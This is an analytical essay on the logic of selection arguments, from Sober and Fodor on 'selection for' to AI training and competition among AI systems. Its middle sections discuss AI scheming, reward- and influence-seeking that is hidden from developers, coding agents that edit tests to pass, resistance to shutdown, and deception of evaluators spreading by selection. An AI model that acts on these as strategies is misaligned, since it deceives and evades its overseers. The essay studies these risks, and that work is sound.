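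4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends on too much else about the animal and its surroundings.

It follows that natural selection is never for just one of two traits that always occur together. Breeding by humans is different because we can ask the breeders which traits they wanted. Farmers who bred animals for wool or milk, for example, also got floppy ears and curly tails.

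Sober accepts the first and third premises and rejects the other two, starting with the one about laws. Biologists have general statements about when selection will favour a trait, though they call them models. In the 1930s, for example, R. A. Fisher explained why parents in many species produce about as many sons as daughters. Suppose 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring and females three. Parents of daughters can then expect more grandchildren than parents of sons, and if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for any population that meets the conditions, including populations that never existed, so it supports the kind of "what if" claim that the argument needs. Sober thinks the model is true a priori. If someone objects that a real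 law must be empirical, he answers that laws in that strict sense are not the only alternative to a mind, so the second premise is false.

The toy also raises a problem for the second premise. Fodor had discussed a version with round red marbles and agreed that the machine sorts by shape, because it is built to let only round things through. His explanation appealed to neither a mind nor a law of selection. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not determine what is selected for in the same way. Hearts, for example, seem to be selected for pumping because the body needs circulating blood, just as the toy selects for smallness because of the size of its holes.

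Experiments can then show which trait matters. Biologists could in principle muffle the heart without affecting its pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see which change harms the animals. They already do something similar with genes that always occur together in the wild, disabling each alone and then both. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, reviewing the book in 2010, likewise read it as denying that there is any fact about which of two correlated traits causes success. The blog post *Useful gathering* (2010) reprints their closing complaint that the book does not engage in any detail with what evolutionary biologists do.

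Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2011), in *What Darwin Got Wrong Update for the paperback edition*, replied that these critics had misread them. They accepted that one of the two traits is the cause and that scientists can find out which, just as someone can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink is making them tipsy by trying each without the other. They argued that natural selection cannot do this, because it cannot run experiments or look inside the animal. In their view, it responds only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for the heart's pumping as for its thumping.

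Contrary to this rejoinder, selection can depend on a trait without anything first identifying that trait as the cause. Large balls stay above a disc because they are too large to fit through its holes, whether or not anyone has distinguished size from colour. Scientists need an experiment to discover that size is the cause, but the sorting would happen without one.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's second objection is a version of the tautology charge. If "there was selection for pumping" simply means that pumping caused reproductive success, they argue, then the theory uses the fact that pumping caused success to explain that same fact. They are right that the definition explains nothing by itself, but biologists use selection for a trait to explain why the trait is common now. Hearts could have helped the animals that had them and still disappeared, through bad luck in a small population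 or because offspring didn't inherit them. Showing that hearts spread because pumping helped therefore requires evidence beyond what shows that pumping helped.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that white fur helped polar bears to hide and that natural historians can trace how. They deny that there is a general theory of what all such successes have in common, because a law covering them all would have to account for every kind of creature and environment. Sober agrees that little of substance unites all cases of selection for a trait. He thinks the useful theories are of intermediate generality, on topics such as sex ratios, foraging and cooperation. The lack of a general theory hardly matters for testability, because a claim about one trait can be tested without it.

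### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the same problem in a trained agent. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this much less often when they had placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels. In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, so colour was the trait that mattered.

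Unlike the heart's thumping, which never helped any animal, running right in CoinRun helped the agent reach the coin. By Sober's definition, there was therefore selection for running right as well as for touching the coin. If the agent had instead tended to head for coins, it would have earned the same reward, and there would have been selection for that tendency. The game's code shows that the grader rewards contact with the coin wherever it lies, but not which of the two tendencies the agent acquired. Researchers could learn that only by placing the coin away from the end of the level.

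With language models, it is less obvious what to vary. *From Personas to Intentions*, a research proposal on the motives of AI systems, argues that most current methods for describing a model's character summarise how it behaves on familiar kinds of input, rather than look for evidence that would favour one account of its motives over another.

### A formula that no data can refute

A little mathematics shows how much of the talk about what training favours is true by definition. Let x stand for something a model might do on a task, and p₀(x) for the probability that it does so before training. In a simple picture of training, reward multiplies each probability by an exponential factor, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1:

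p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(ηR(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) · exp(ηR(x))

R(x) is the reward for x, and η now stands for the total amount of selection so far, where earlier it stood for the size of one step. Let f be any trait that can be given a number, such as the length of an answer. To see how the average of f changes as selection continues, differentiate the logarithm of p(x) with respect to η. The result is R(x) − E[R], the amount by which the reward for x exceeds the current average. Therefore

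dE[f]/dη = Σ f(x) · p(x) · (R(x) − E[R]) = E[fR] − E[f] · E[R] = Cov(f, R)

The average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward. This covariance is positive when behaviours with more of the trait tend to earn more reward, and negative when they tend to earn less.

This is a close relative of an equation that George Price published in 1970 for the change in an average trait over one generation:

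Δf̄ = Cov(w, f)/w̄ + E(w · Δf)/w̄

Here w is the number of offspring and a bar marks an average. The second term covers differences between parents and offspring. It is zero in the simple picture of training, because changing an answer's probability doesn't change its length.

Neither equation can conflict with an observation. If covariance with reward is positive but answers get shorter, then either training did not follow the exponential rule or a measurement was wrong. The formula has the same status as Sober's consequence laws, which describe the effects of selection but not its source. It also measures only selection of a trait, not selection for it. Every small ball is green and every green ball is small, so the two traits have exactly the same covariance with reaching the bottom. To that extent, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were right that correlations alone do not show which trait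 was selected for. The formula also fits Matthen and Ariew's view that fitness values only measure change.

Suppose a model acts on one of three motives each time it attempts a task. It starts with motive A on 20% of attempts, B on 70% and C on 10%. Acting on A or B earns a reward of 1, while acting on C earns 0.6. The average reward is then 0.96, and the covariances with reward are

A: 0.20 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.008
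B: 0.70 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.028
C: 0.10 × (0.6 − 0.96) = −0.036

A and B grow at the expense of C. At η = 5, the exponential factors are e⁵ ≈ 148.4 for A and B and e³ ≈ 20.1 for C, which gives the shares in the fourth column of the table. C has almost disappeared, but there are still 3.5 cases of B for every case of A. Further selection can't change that ratio, because the two motives earn the same reward. A motive that earned full reward but started at 0.001% would have reached only about 0.0011%.

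| Motive | Reward | Share at the start | Share after exponential reweighting, η = 5 | Share under a plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 21.9% | 11.6% |
| B | 1 | 70% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| C | 0.6 | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The last column uses a different rule. The model has one adjustable score for each motive and acts on a motive with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training uses the simplest reinforcement learning update, in which reward scales each change to the scores. With small steps, averaged over many attempts, each score changes in proportion to p(x) · (R(x) − E[R]), so a common motive's score changes more than a rare one's with the same reward. By the time C has fallen to 1.5%, there are about 7.5 cases of B for every case of A. A has lost nearly half its share, even though it earned full reward throughout and its covariance with reward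 was always positive.

The claim that real training approximates exponential reweighting is therefore substantial, and it could be false. There is some reason to expect it to hold, because developers often train a language model to raise its reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by 1/η, the reweighted distribution is the exact solution to this optimisation problem. But a training run may stop well short of the solution, and parameter changes that strengthen one behaviour usually affect others too.

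Researchers with two checkpoints and a reward log can check how good the approximation is. Taking logarithms of the exponential rule gives

ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) = ηR(x) − ln Z

A plot of the left-hand side against reward for many outputs should be a straight line. If outputs with equal reward changed in probability by different factors, that would be evidence against the approximation. A fall in average reward under the same grader would also be evidence against it, because setting f equal to R in the covariance formula shows that average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward, which is never negative.

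Researchers can also test a claim about one particular covariance, such as the claim that a grader gives flattering answers higher rewards. They can sample a thousand answers from a checkpoint, have people rate how flattering each one is, and compare the ratings with the rewards. The covariance may be zero or negative. If it is positive, they still have to edit the flattery out of some answers and score them again, because the flattering answers may also have been the accurate ones.

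### Motives that fit training equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the same kind of reasoning to motives, even though they can't be read directly from an answer as a word count can. In the essay's causal diagram, an AI's actions lead to outcomes such as passed tests, which lead to reward. Reward then gives whatever motivated the actions more influence over the AI once it is in use. One can judge how fit a motive is by finding its object in the diagram and asking whether an AI that pursued that object would thereby increase the motive's influence.

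According to a footnote, one could define a motive's fitness under idealised reinforcement learning as the correlation between its object and reward, but the correlation has to hold even as the AI pursues that object. An AI that wants a high number in the reward log will do well in training as long as passing tests is its best way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that the training algorithm uses, the edits will not increase the motive's influence. A covariance measured before the AI learned to edit the log would therefore be a poor guide to what happened afterwards.

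Three families of motive are fully fit in the diagram. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected or at something just before selection in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers aim at a consequence of being selected. A schemer might want as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and seek influence after training to get them. Kludges, as Mallen calls them, are bundles of narrower motives. A kludge might combine a wish to pass tests, including faulty ones, with a wish to please the reward model, in proportions that together earn full reward.

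If the grader is flawed, the motive the developers intended earns less than any of these. It corresponds to C in the table, while a fitness-seeking motive and a scheming one could be A and B. Mallen compares his account to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes prior probabilities. Training is strong evidence against C but does not favor either A or B over the other. He warns against predicting that the motive that gained most from training will be the most common at the end, because another motive may still be if it began with a large enough share.

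The account does predict how changes to training would affect an AI's motives. More varied training should favour general motives over bundles of narrow ones. With only a few kinds of grader, a bundle can contain one narrow motive for each and earn as much reward as anything else. But when training keeps adding new kinds of task, a bundle has no motive for the latest one, and an AI that already knows what would score well there will come to rely on a more general motive, such as fitness-seeking or scheming. Process-based supervision, in which developers reward the steps an AI takes and not the results, should weaken an AI's interest in results that no longer earn reward. Schemers should do as well as before, since they will do whatever gets them selected.

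### What the account leaves to implicit priors

Everything else that affects which motive emerges falls under "implicit priors", which Mallen describes as something of a catch-all. These include pretraining, simplicity and speed. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal that applies everywhere could take fewer parameters to store than many narrow ones. Speed favours bundles, because a ready-made habit takes less computation than working out what would earn reward. It also favours fitness-seekers over schemers, who have to reason that reward will serve some further end. If that further reasoning never makes a difference in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. But there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking fitness, so a simple count of possibilities favours schemers. The motives that developers intended may also start out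 more likely if training documents describe them prominently.

Readers of the essay questioned two of these. One objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals a neural network tends to learn. Another asked whether speed is a prior at all, because slowness could count against a motive only by lowering reward. Mallen replied that a penalty on long answers works that way, but that a network's fixed number of layers also limits how much step-by-step reasoning it can do before each word, whatever the grader rewards.

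The priors favor different outcomes and nobody has measured their strengths, so the account does not yet predict which of the three families will emerge. A defender could therefore explain away any unwelcome result. If varied training produced bundles, for example, a defender could say that speed had mattered more than expected. Researchers could prevent this by estimating the strength of a prior in one set of training runs and using the estimate to predict the results of another.

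### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Fitness-seekers are not all alike either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three idealised kinds, while expecting real systems to have more mixed motives.

The most familiar kind seeks reward on the current episode. The essay defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so it need not coincide with a conversation. If a model writes code and then earns a separate reward for reporting whether it cheated, the report belongs to a new episode, and a model of this kind would readily admit to cheating.

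Another kind seeks a high return on each single action. Return is the quantity that basic reinforcement learning uses to strengthen the action taken at time t:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a number, at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Language models usually receive one reward, at the end of the episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), every action then has a return equal to that reward, and seeking one is the same as seeking the other. The two differ when developers score actions separately. Suppose they score a plan only for its clarity, and the code that follows only for passing tests. A model that seeks reward over the whole episode would write a muddled plan if that helped the code to pass, but one that seeks return on each action would not. Redwood Research thinks this second kind might be less dangerous, because it would be nearly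 impossible to seize power with one action and separate actions might find it hard to cooperate.

The third kind seeks influence over what the AI does in deployment, and will give up reward to get it. It behaves like the others as long as selection depends on reward alone. But developers also inspect a model before releasing it, and an AI that takes every available reward may reveal that it seeks reward. Experiments could separate the motives by offering an AI a high reward for conduct that would stop developers from deploying it. The relevant R therefore has to include whatever leads developers to keep or discard a model, as well as the grader's score. Redwood Research concludes that developers who keep training against visible reward-seeking may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect.

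Details of the training algorithm can favour influence-seeking too. Many algorithms limit how far an action's probability can change in one step, often to about 20%. Once an action reaches the limit, extra reward does not strengthen selection, so training will favour a motive to seek influence directly over a motive to make sacrifices for enormous rewards. This limit is another reason real training may depart from exponential reweighting.

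### What the author says it omits

Mallen has since said that he should have been clearer about what the account leaves out. He thinks its most serious omission is the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might matter more than anything in the diagram. He compares AIs with people, whose motives depend a great deal on culture as well as on selection among their ancestors. AI systems that share memories or keep learning after release may change their motives in a similar way. He expects such processes to matter more later, because current systems tend to lose coherence over very long tasks.

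In the original essay, Mallen acknowledges a limitation that is now easier to investigate. If developers catch and penalise an AI early in training for one way of cheating, it may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have scored well. Mallen grants that if the results of training often depend on the order of events as well as the rewards, his account would be of little use for predicting motives. Researchers could train several copies of a model on the same tasks with the same grader, vary only the order of the tasks, and then test the copies in situations where the candidate motives lead to different behaviour. Large differences between the copies would count against the account.

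## Competition among AI systems as natural selection

Selection continues after training ends. Developers choose which models to release and build on, and customers choose which to buy. AI systems may one day make some of these choices. Suppose two companies sell coding agents of equal skill. One agent reports when its code fails a test, while the other edits the test so that the code passes. If customers look only at test results, the second agent will sell better and other companies may imitate it, even if no grader rewarded the edits during training.

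Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among AI systems is natural selection in the full sense and will probably produce AIs dangerous to people.

### From three conditions to selfish AIs

Hendrycks's argument starts from the three conditions for natural selection, which Lewontin stated in general terms in 1970: variation, retention (later individuals resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness. None of these conditions refers to genes, and Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many different agents. Developers modify old models to make new ones, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. Customers also adopt some products more than others. He argues that web browsers already evolve this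 way. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind its rival, Chrome.

The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks thinks that selfish traits will, and he defines selfishness as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction "never break the law", so it will do better whenever it can gain from breaking the law undetected. He doubts that the mechanisms behind cooperation in animals will protect people. One is returning favours, but humans may soon have little to offer an AI. Another is helping relatives, but an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs. He concludes that the conditions guarantee selection, so the only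 open question is its strength, which depends on how quickly AIs change, how much they vary and how hard their makers compete.

### What the definitions settle

Hendrycks writes that an AI that does not preserve itself will "by definition" be less likely to propagate. This is close to a tautology if "preserve itself" means "continue to exist". But his example is an AI that makes itself difficult to switch off, and whether such AIs propagate more is an empirical question. A program that stops on command may run on millions of machines, and customers might abandon one that resists shutdown. Hendrycks grants in an appendix that self-preservation, power-seeking and collusion with other agents can all lower fitness. The definition is therefore no reason to expect that resistance to shutdown will spread.

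Hendrycks's conclusion has the same ambiguity. He uses "fitness" for the degree to which an AI propagates. Most philosophers of biology gave up this kind of outcome definition for the propensity interpretation. If selfish behaviour is whatever increases an AI's propagation, "selection favours selfish AIs" means only that selection favours whatever propagates. He says that even a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense, because her death helps relatives that carry the same information. By the same reasoning, an obedient assistant that spreads because customers like obedience would be selfish too. The conclusion is alarming only if "selfish" also implies deceiving people or seeking power over them, and the definition can't show that such AIs will spread fastest.

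Hendrycks offers evidence about which traits have spread, and argues that the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The learned systems that replaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand, and language models have acquired abilities that their developers did not predict.

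This claim could have been false, so it is not a tautology. In Sober's terms, it establishes selection *of* opacity but leaves open whether there was selection *for* it. Developers may have switched to learned systems because those systems performed better, with opacity as a by-product, like the green color of the small balls in the toy. Opaque systems spread either way, but the two explanations predict different outcomes for a transparent system that performs equally well. It should do just as well in the market if opacity is a by-product, and worse if opacity itself helps, perhaps by hiding faults from buyers.

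The more exact version of the conditions in the appendix, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, requires evidence of this kind. A trait must covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and this must be partly because the trait affects how much they leave. The covariance identity cannot establish that causal link, so anyone who applies the argument to deception or power-seeking has to show separately that the trait helps AIs spread.

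### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three conditions and has produced meekness and obedience. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and for many breeds people have killed or sterilised aggressive dogs and let gentle ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will happen. But they hold that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfish creatures.

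Hendrycks anticipated some of this. He sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection because competition limits what people can choose. A developer who would prefer a safer model may have to release a more competitive one, and he thinks one can easily interpret that choice as natural selection. He has a fair point that the selectors may have little freedom, but if he relies on it, his conclusion no longer follows from the three conditions. It depends on what customers, regulators and rival companies reward, and they could reward safety.

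Competition in aviation selected for safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers cared about accidents and governments regulated the industry. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. These cases refute the general claim that competition makes dangerous technologies more dangerous, but they don't show whether competition will make AI safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses, and so more ways to fail, and that its makers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft. Another difference is that people can select for safety only if they can tell which products are safe. Passengers hear about plane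 crashes, but a coding agent's customers may never discover that it edited their tests.

An AI that understands how people select AI systems might also hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection threatens to be circular, because only an AI that is already selfish would have a reason to hide it. That seems too strong, because a theory of selection can take the first appearance of a variant as given. If training happens to give a few models a slight preference for staying in use, and testers discard only the models that reveal it, the share of models that conceal it will grow. Someone still has to show that such models arise. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that, on a Darwinian account, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

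Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, whether or not it is safe, so weapons that an army selects for lethality would count. They agree with Hendrycks that selection would probably make AIs selfish if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. This was not happening when they wrote, since people decided which models to develop and release. They add that even AIs in charge of their own development would probably plan it, so selection still wouldn't be blind.

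### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what selection would do if AIs designed their successors while people controlled the computing power. Let Q_nm be the probability that a successor designed by program m is program n. Let f_m be the fitness of m, meaning the amount of computing resource that people allocate to its descendants. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

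y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm · f_m · y_m(t), summed over m

Genetic mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents programs as points on an endlessly branching tree, where no lineage can return to an earlier point. Even an exact copy counts as a new point.

Average fitness need not rise in this model. If offspring were always identical to their parents, average fitness would rise in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. This is no longer guaranteed when AIs design their successors. If every AI designs exactly one kind of successor, and each successor is a little worse than its designer, fitness can fall towards zero, and selection cannot stop it because there are no alternatives to select. In the long run, what matters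 is how well a program's descendants do, which Harris measures by the long-run geometric mean of their average fitness in each generation. Pence and Ramsey's definition of biological fitness is similarly based on long-run growth.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level, f*, under two further assumptions. The first is that fitness is bounded, so f* is finite. The second is "η-locking", which means that every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy keeps the same fitness and produces only copies like itself.

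To see how locking works, suppose the first program has fitness 2. A tenth of its successors are locked copies, and the rest are poor redesigns whose descendants all have fitness 1. Average fitness drops from 2 to 1.1. But the locked copies double in every generation while the redesigns only replace themselves, so the locked share rises from 10% to 64% after four more generations and to 99% after ten. Average fitness therefore climbs back towards 2, whereas without the locked copies it would have dropped to 1 and stayed there.

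The general proof uses the same idea. For any level a just below f*, the locked programs fitter than a multiply by more than a in each generation. All other programs together multiply by at most a, because the less fit ones cannot grow faster than that and the fitter ones lose at least a share η of their offspring to the locked group. The locked group therefore takes over, however close a is to f*. If fitness has no upper limit, the proof fails, and programs of very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

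High fitness does not mean that the programs are good for people. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

If the two assumptions hold and successors inherit capability and deception independently, both contributions approach their maximum. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though it would not prevent reward hacking.

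The independence assumption matters because deception is sure to spread in the model only if it doesn't reduce capability too much. Suppose the most capable program possible scores 3 for capability but cannot deceive anyone, while the best deceptive program scores 2 for capability and 0.5 for deception. With locking, the deceptive program dies out because its total is only 2.5, even though deception adds to its fitness.

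### Testing whether the theorem applies

No observation could refute the theorem. If average fitness fell permanently in a population of AIs, this would show that one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold for that population. The theorem is a consequence law in Sober's sense, but whether it describes the AI industry is an empirical question. Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs do not communicate, combine their code or change how they design successors in response to what rivals or people do.

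Locking is probably the easiest assumption to check. Researchers could record how often an older model stays in service unchanged after a new generation is released, and whether it keeps receiving the same resources. A saved checkpoint that nobody runs would not count, since it has no descendants. If developers routinely withdraw old models, or customers switch to better ones, the copies do not keep their fitness and the theorem doesn't apply.

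To test the claim about deception, researchers could give evaluators pairs of equally capable agents, one of which conceals its failures, and measure how much computing power the evaluators allocate to each. If the agent that conceals its failures gets no more than the other, deception adds nothing to fitness under those evaluators. To test the independence assumption, researchers could then have both agents design successors and compare the successors' capabilities. They would also need a measure of fitness that doesn't depend on which programs spread, such as a published rule that allocates computing power by test score.

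A similar comparison bears on the dispute about selfishness. Researchers could check whether systems that resist shutdown gain or lose users over several generations, relative to systems of similar price and capability that don't resist. A steady loss would support Boudry and Friederich, and a steady gain would support Hendrycks.

How much deception spreads should also depend on how well tests measure what matters. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats each model as a set of beliefs, each with a test signal and a true value. Models with better test results reproduce more. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative, whatever the model intends. About 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive when signal and value were uncorrelated, compared with an expected 25% at the start, and none did when the two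 were perfectly correlated. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs. In more complex versions, deception fell significantly without a loss in test performance only when evaluators improved, tests adapted and beliefs mutated.

Better examiners leave fewer deceptive models, a conclusion Eicher calls relatively trivial. The simulation takes the correlation as an input, so it cannot show how high the correlation is for real tests. Researchers could estimate it by comparing models' scores before release with the benefit and harm the models cause afterwards. Developers rarely release models that score badly, so the data would include few low scores. Researchers would have to allow for this, because it could make a good test look uninformative.

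## Reinforcement, utility and surprisal as concepts that can fit any data

Anyone who claims that the fittest AI systems spread needs a measure of fitness other than how far they spread. Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. Psychologists explain learning by reinforcement, economists explain choices by utility, and some linguists explain slow reading by surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is in its context. Critics in each field have complained that the explanation would fit whatever people or animals did.

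### The law of effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that animals come to repeat responses that have satisfying results, which psychologists call the law of effect. He wanted to avoid talk of feelings, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that an animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. B. F. Skinner later defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen the response that came before it. In a 1947 review, Leo Postman objected that psychologists usually discover what satisfies an animal by seeing what it learns. If so, they can't cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning.

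Paul Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), replied that Skinner's definition is not circular in either of the usual senses. It relies on "stimulus", "response" and "strength", which psychologists can define without mentioning reinforcement, and nobody had tried to prove the law by assuming it. But Meehl admitted a remaining worry. Every response changes something the animal senses, even if only the feeling in its own muscles. If the response then becomes stronger, a defender of the law can call one of those changes the reinforcer, whatever those changes were.

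To answer this worry, Meehl imagined a scientist from Mars who knows nothing of pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. After many runs, the rat turns right almost every time. Turning right brings it closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right and takes it into a box with knots in the wood and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these consequences one by one and finds that only the seeds matter, since the rat develops no preference without them. The Martian has learned that seeds strengthen right turns in a hungry rat, a claim that could have been false.

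He then offers seeds for pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. If seeds strengthen every response that rats can learn, Meehl calls them a trans-situational reinforcer. He used this idea to state two laws:

- Weak Law of Effect: anything that strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all learnable responses.
- Strong Law of Effect: learning strengthens a response only if a trans-situational reinforcer follows it.

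Under the Weak Law, an experimenter can identify a reinforcer in one situation and predict its effect in another. A stimulus that strengthens one response but fails to strengthen another would count against the law, as long as the animal can learn the other response. Experimenters have to establish separately that it can, by showing that some experience strengthens that response. Meehl allowed for cases in which a stronger response interferes. It would be very hard to train a hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, for example, because the cat would eat the liver. But he expected experimenters to identify the interfering response.

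Meehl compared reinforcement with force, much as Sober later compared fitness with force. If force is by definition whatever accelerates a mass, a physicist who saw glasses float off the table at a séance would probably conclude that an unknown kind of force was at work. But physicists still had to discover when forces arise, as Oersted did when he found that an electric current moves a compass needle. Psychologists likewise have to discover which things reinforce.

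Meehl conceded that the Strong Law was harder to refute. Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze without food. Their errors fell sharply once he introduced food, which suggested that they had already learned the maze without a reward. But a defender of the law could reply that something had mildly reinforced the rats from the start, and that this early learning made the food more effective. Meehl thought few experiments could rule out such replies as long as the law did not specify amounts or times.

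### Premack's challenge to the Weak Law

Premack (1959) proposed, in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the animal does the first at a higher rate than the second when nothing restricts either. An experimenter can measure both rates first and then predict which activity will reinforce which. An activity of middling frequency should reinforce less frequent ones but not more frequent ones, so on this view the Weak Law is false.

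Premack tested his rule on 33 first-grade children. He let each child use a candy dispenser and a pinball machine freely for 15 minutes, and 61% played pinball more often than they ate candy. A few days later, half of these pinball players had to eat a piece of candy before each turn. Their candy consumption rose by a median of 19 pieces, compared with 4 for the pinball players who could still play freely. Among the children who had eaten candy more often than they played, those who now had to play for their candy increased their play by a median of 9 turns, compared with none for the control group. Pinball therefore reinforced eating in some children, and candy reinforced pinball in others. This supported Premack's rule but did not contradict the Weak Law, because he reported no case in which candy or pinball strengthened one learnable response but not another.

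In *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* (1963), Premack looked for such a case with four Cebus monkeys and four devices: a lever, a plunger, a door and a lever that moved horizontally. He first counted how often each monkey operated each device when it was free to do so. Then he presented the devices in pairs and locked one of them, so that a monkey had to operate the free device to unlock the other. Only one monkey, Chicko, had clear and consistent preferences among the devices. The table gives four of his nine results.

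| Free device | Device it unlocked | Uses of the free device per hour, presented alone | Uses per hour when it unlocked the other device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunger | Door | 78 | 214 |
| Lever | Horizontal lever | 270 | 342 |
| Lever | Door | 270 | 245 |
| Horizontal lever | Door | 543 | 424 |

Access to the door made Chicko use the plunger much more, but it did not make him use the horizontal lever more. Premack concluded that the door was a reinforcer for one response and not for another, contrary to Meehl's assumption. He believed this was the first direct test of the assumption, and suggested that the assumption had lasted so long mainly because nobody had tested it.

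By Meehl's own standard, the horizontal lever is a doubtful counterexample, because Premack never showed that anything could make Chicko use it more. The ordinary lever is a better one. Chicko used it more when it unlocked the horizontal lever, which shows that he could learn to, but not when it unlocked the door. Even this evidence is imperfect, because Premack ran these sessions daily but had measured the original rates at four-day intervals. Monkeys use a device less when they see it more often, so the daily sessions could have hidden a weak effect of the door. The other monkeys' results were also hard to reconcile with Premack's own rule. Gimbel used the horizontal lever three times as often as the plunger, but he used the plunger less when it unlocked the horizontal lever.

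Experiments on rats provide stronger evidence. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, review Premack's finding that running in a wheel could reinforce drinking in rats, and drinking could reinforce running, depending on which the rats were more inclined to do at the time. He reversed the relation by changing what he deprived the rats of. This is compatible with Meehl's account, which ties each reinforcer to a schedule of deprivation and so treats water for a thirsty rat and water for a sated one as separate cases. But in 1979 Timberlake and Wozny kept the deprivation the same and reversed the relation between running and eating by changing only the terms of exchange during the session. The rats ran more when the terms restricted their access to food, and ate more when the terms restricted their access to the wheel.

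Premack's rule cannot explain this either, since it allows only the more frequent activity to reinforce the other. Timberlake and James Allison had proposed a different condition in 1974. Suppose a subject must do an amount I of one activity to earn an amount C of another, and would do O_I and O_C of them if free to choose. The schedule should strengthen the required activity if

I/C > O_I/O_C

For example, a child with free time plays for 30 minutes and reads for 10. If she has to play for 9 minutes to earn each minute of reading, her usual half-hour of play earns only about 3 minutes of reading. I/C is 9 and O_I/O_C is 3, so she should play more, even though she normally plays much more than she reads.

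Meehl had written that exceptions to the Weak Law would not be especially serious, because psychologists could hope to generalise about them. This condition is such a generalisation. Psychologists could discover that the Weak Law was wrong as a general claim only because Meehl had specified what would count against it.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Economists infer what people want from what they choose. In 1962 Joan Robinson complained that this made utility circular, since people buy goods because the goods have utility, and the evidence of that utility is that people buy them. Computer scientists later met a more exact form of the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer what reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero in every situation always fits. Any other constant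 reward fits too, because every policy (a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation) then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal.

Excluding constant rewards is not enough. If the reward may depend on the agent's actions, someone can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes the agent's policy the only optimal one.

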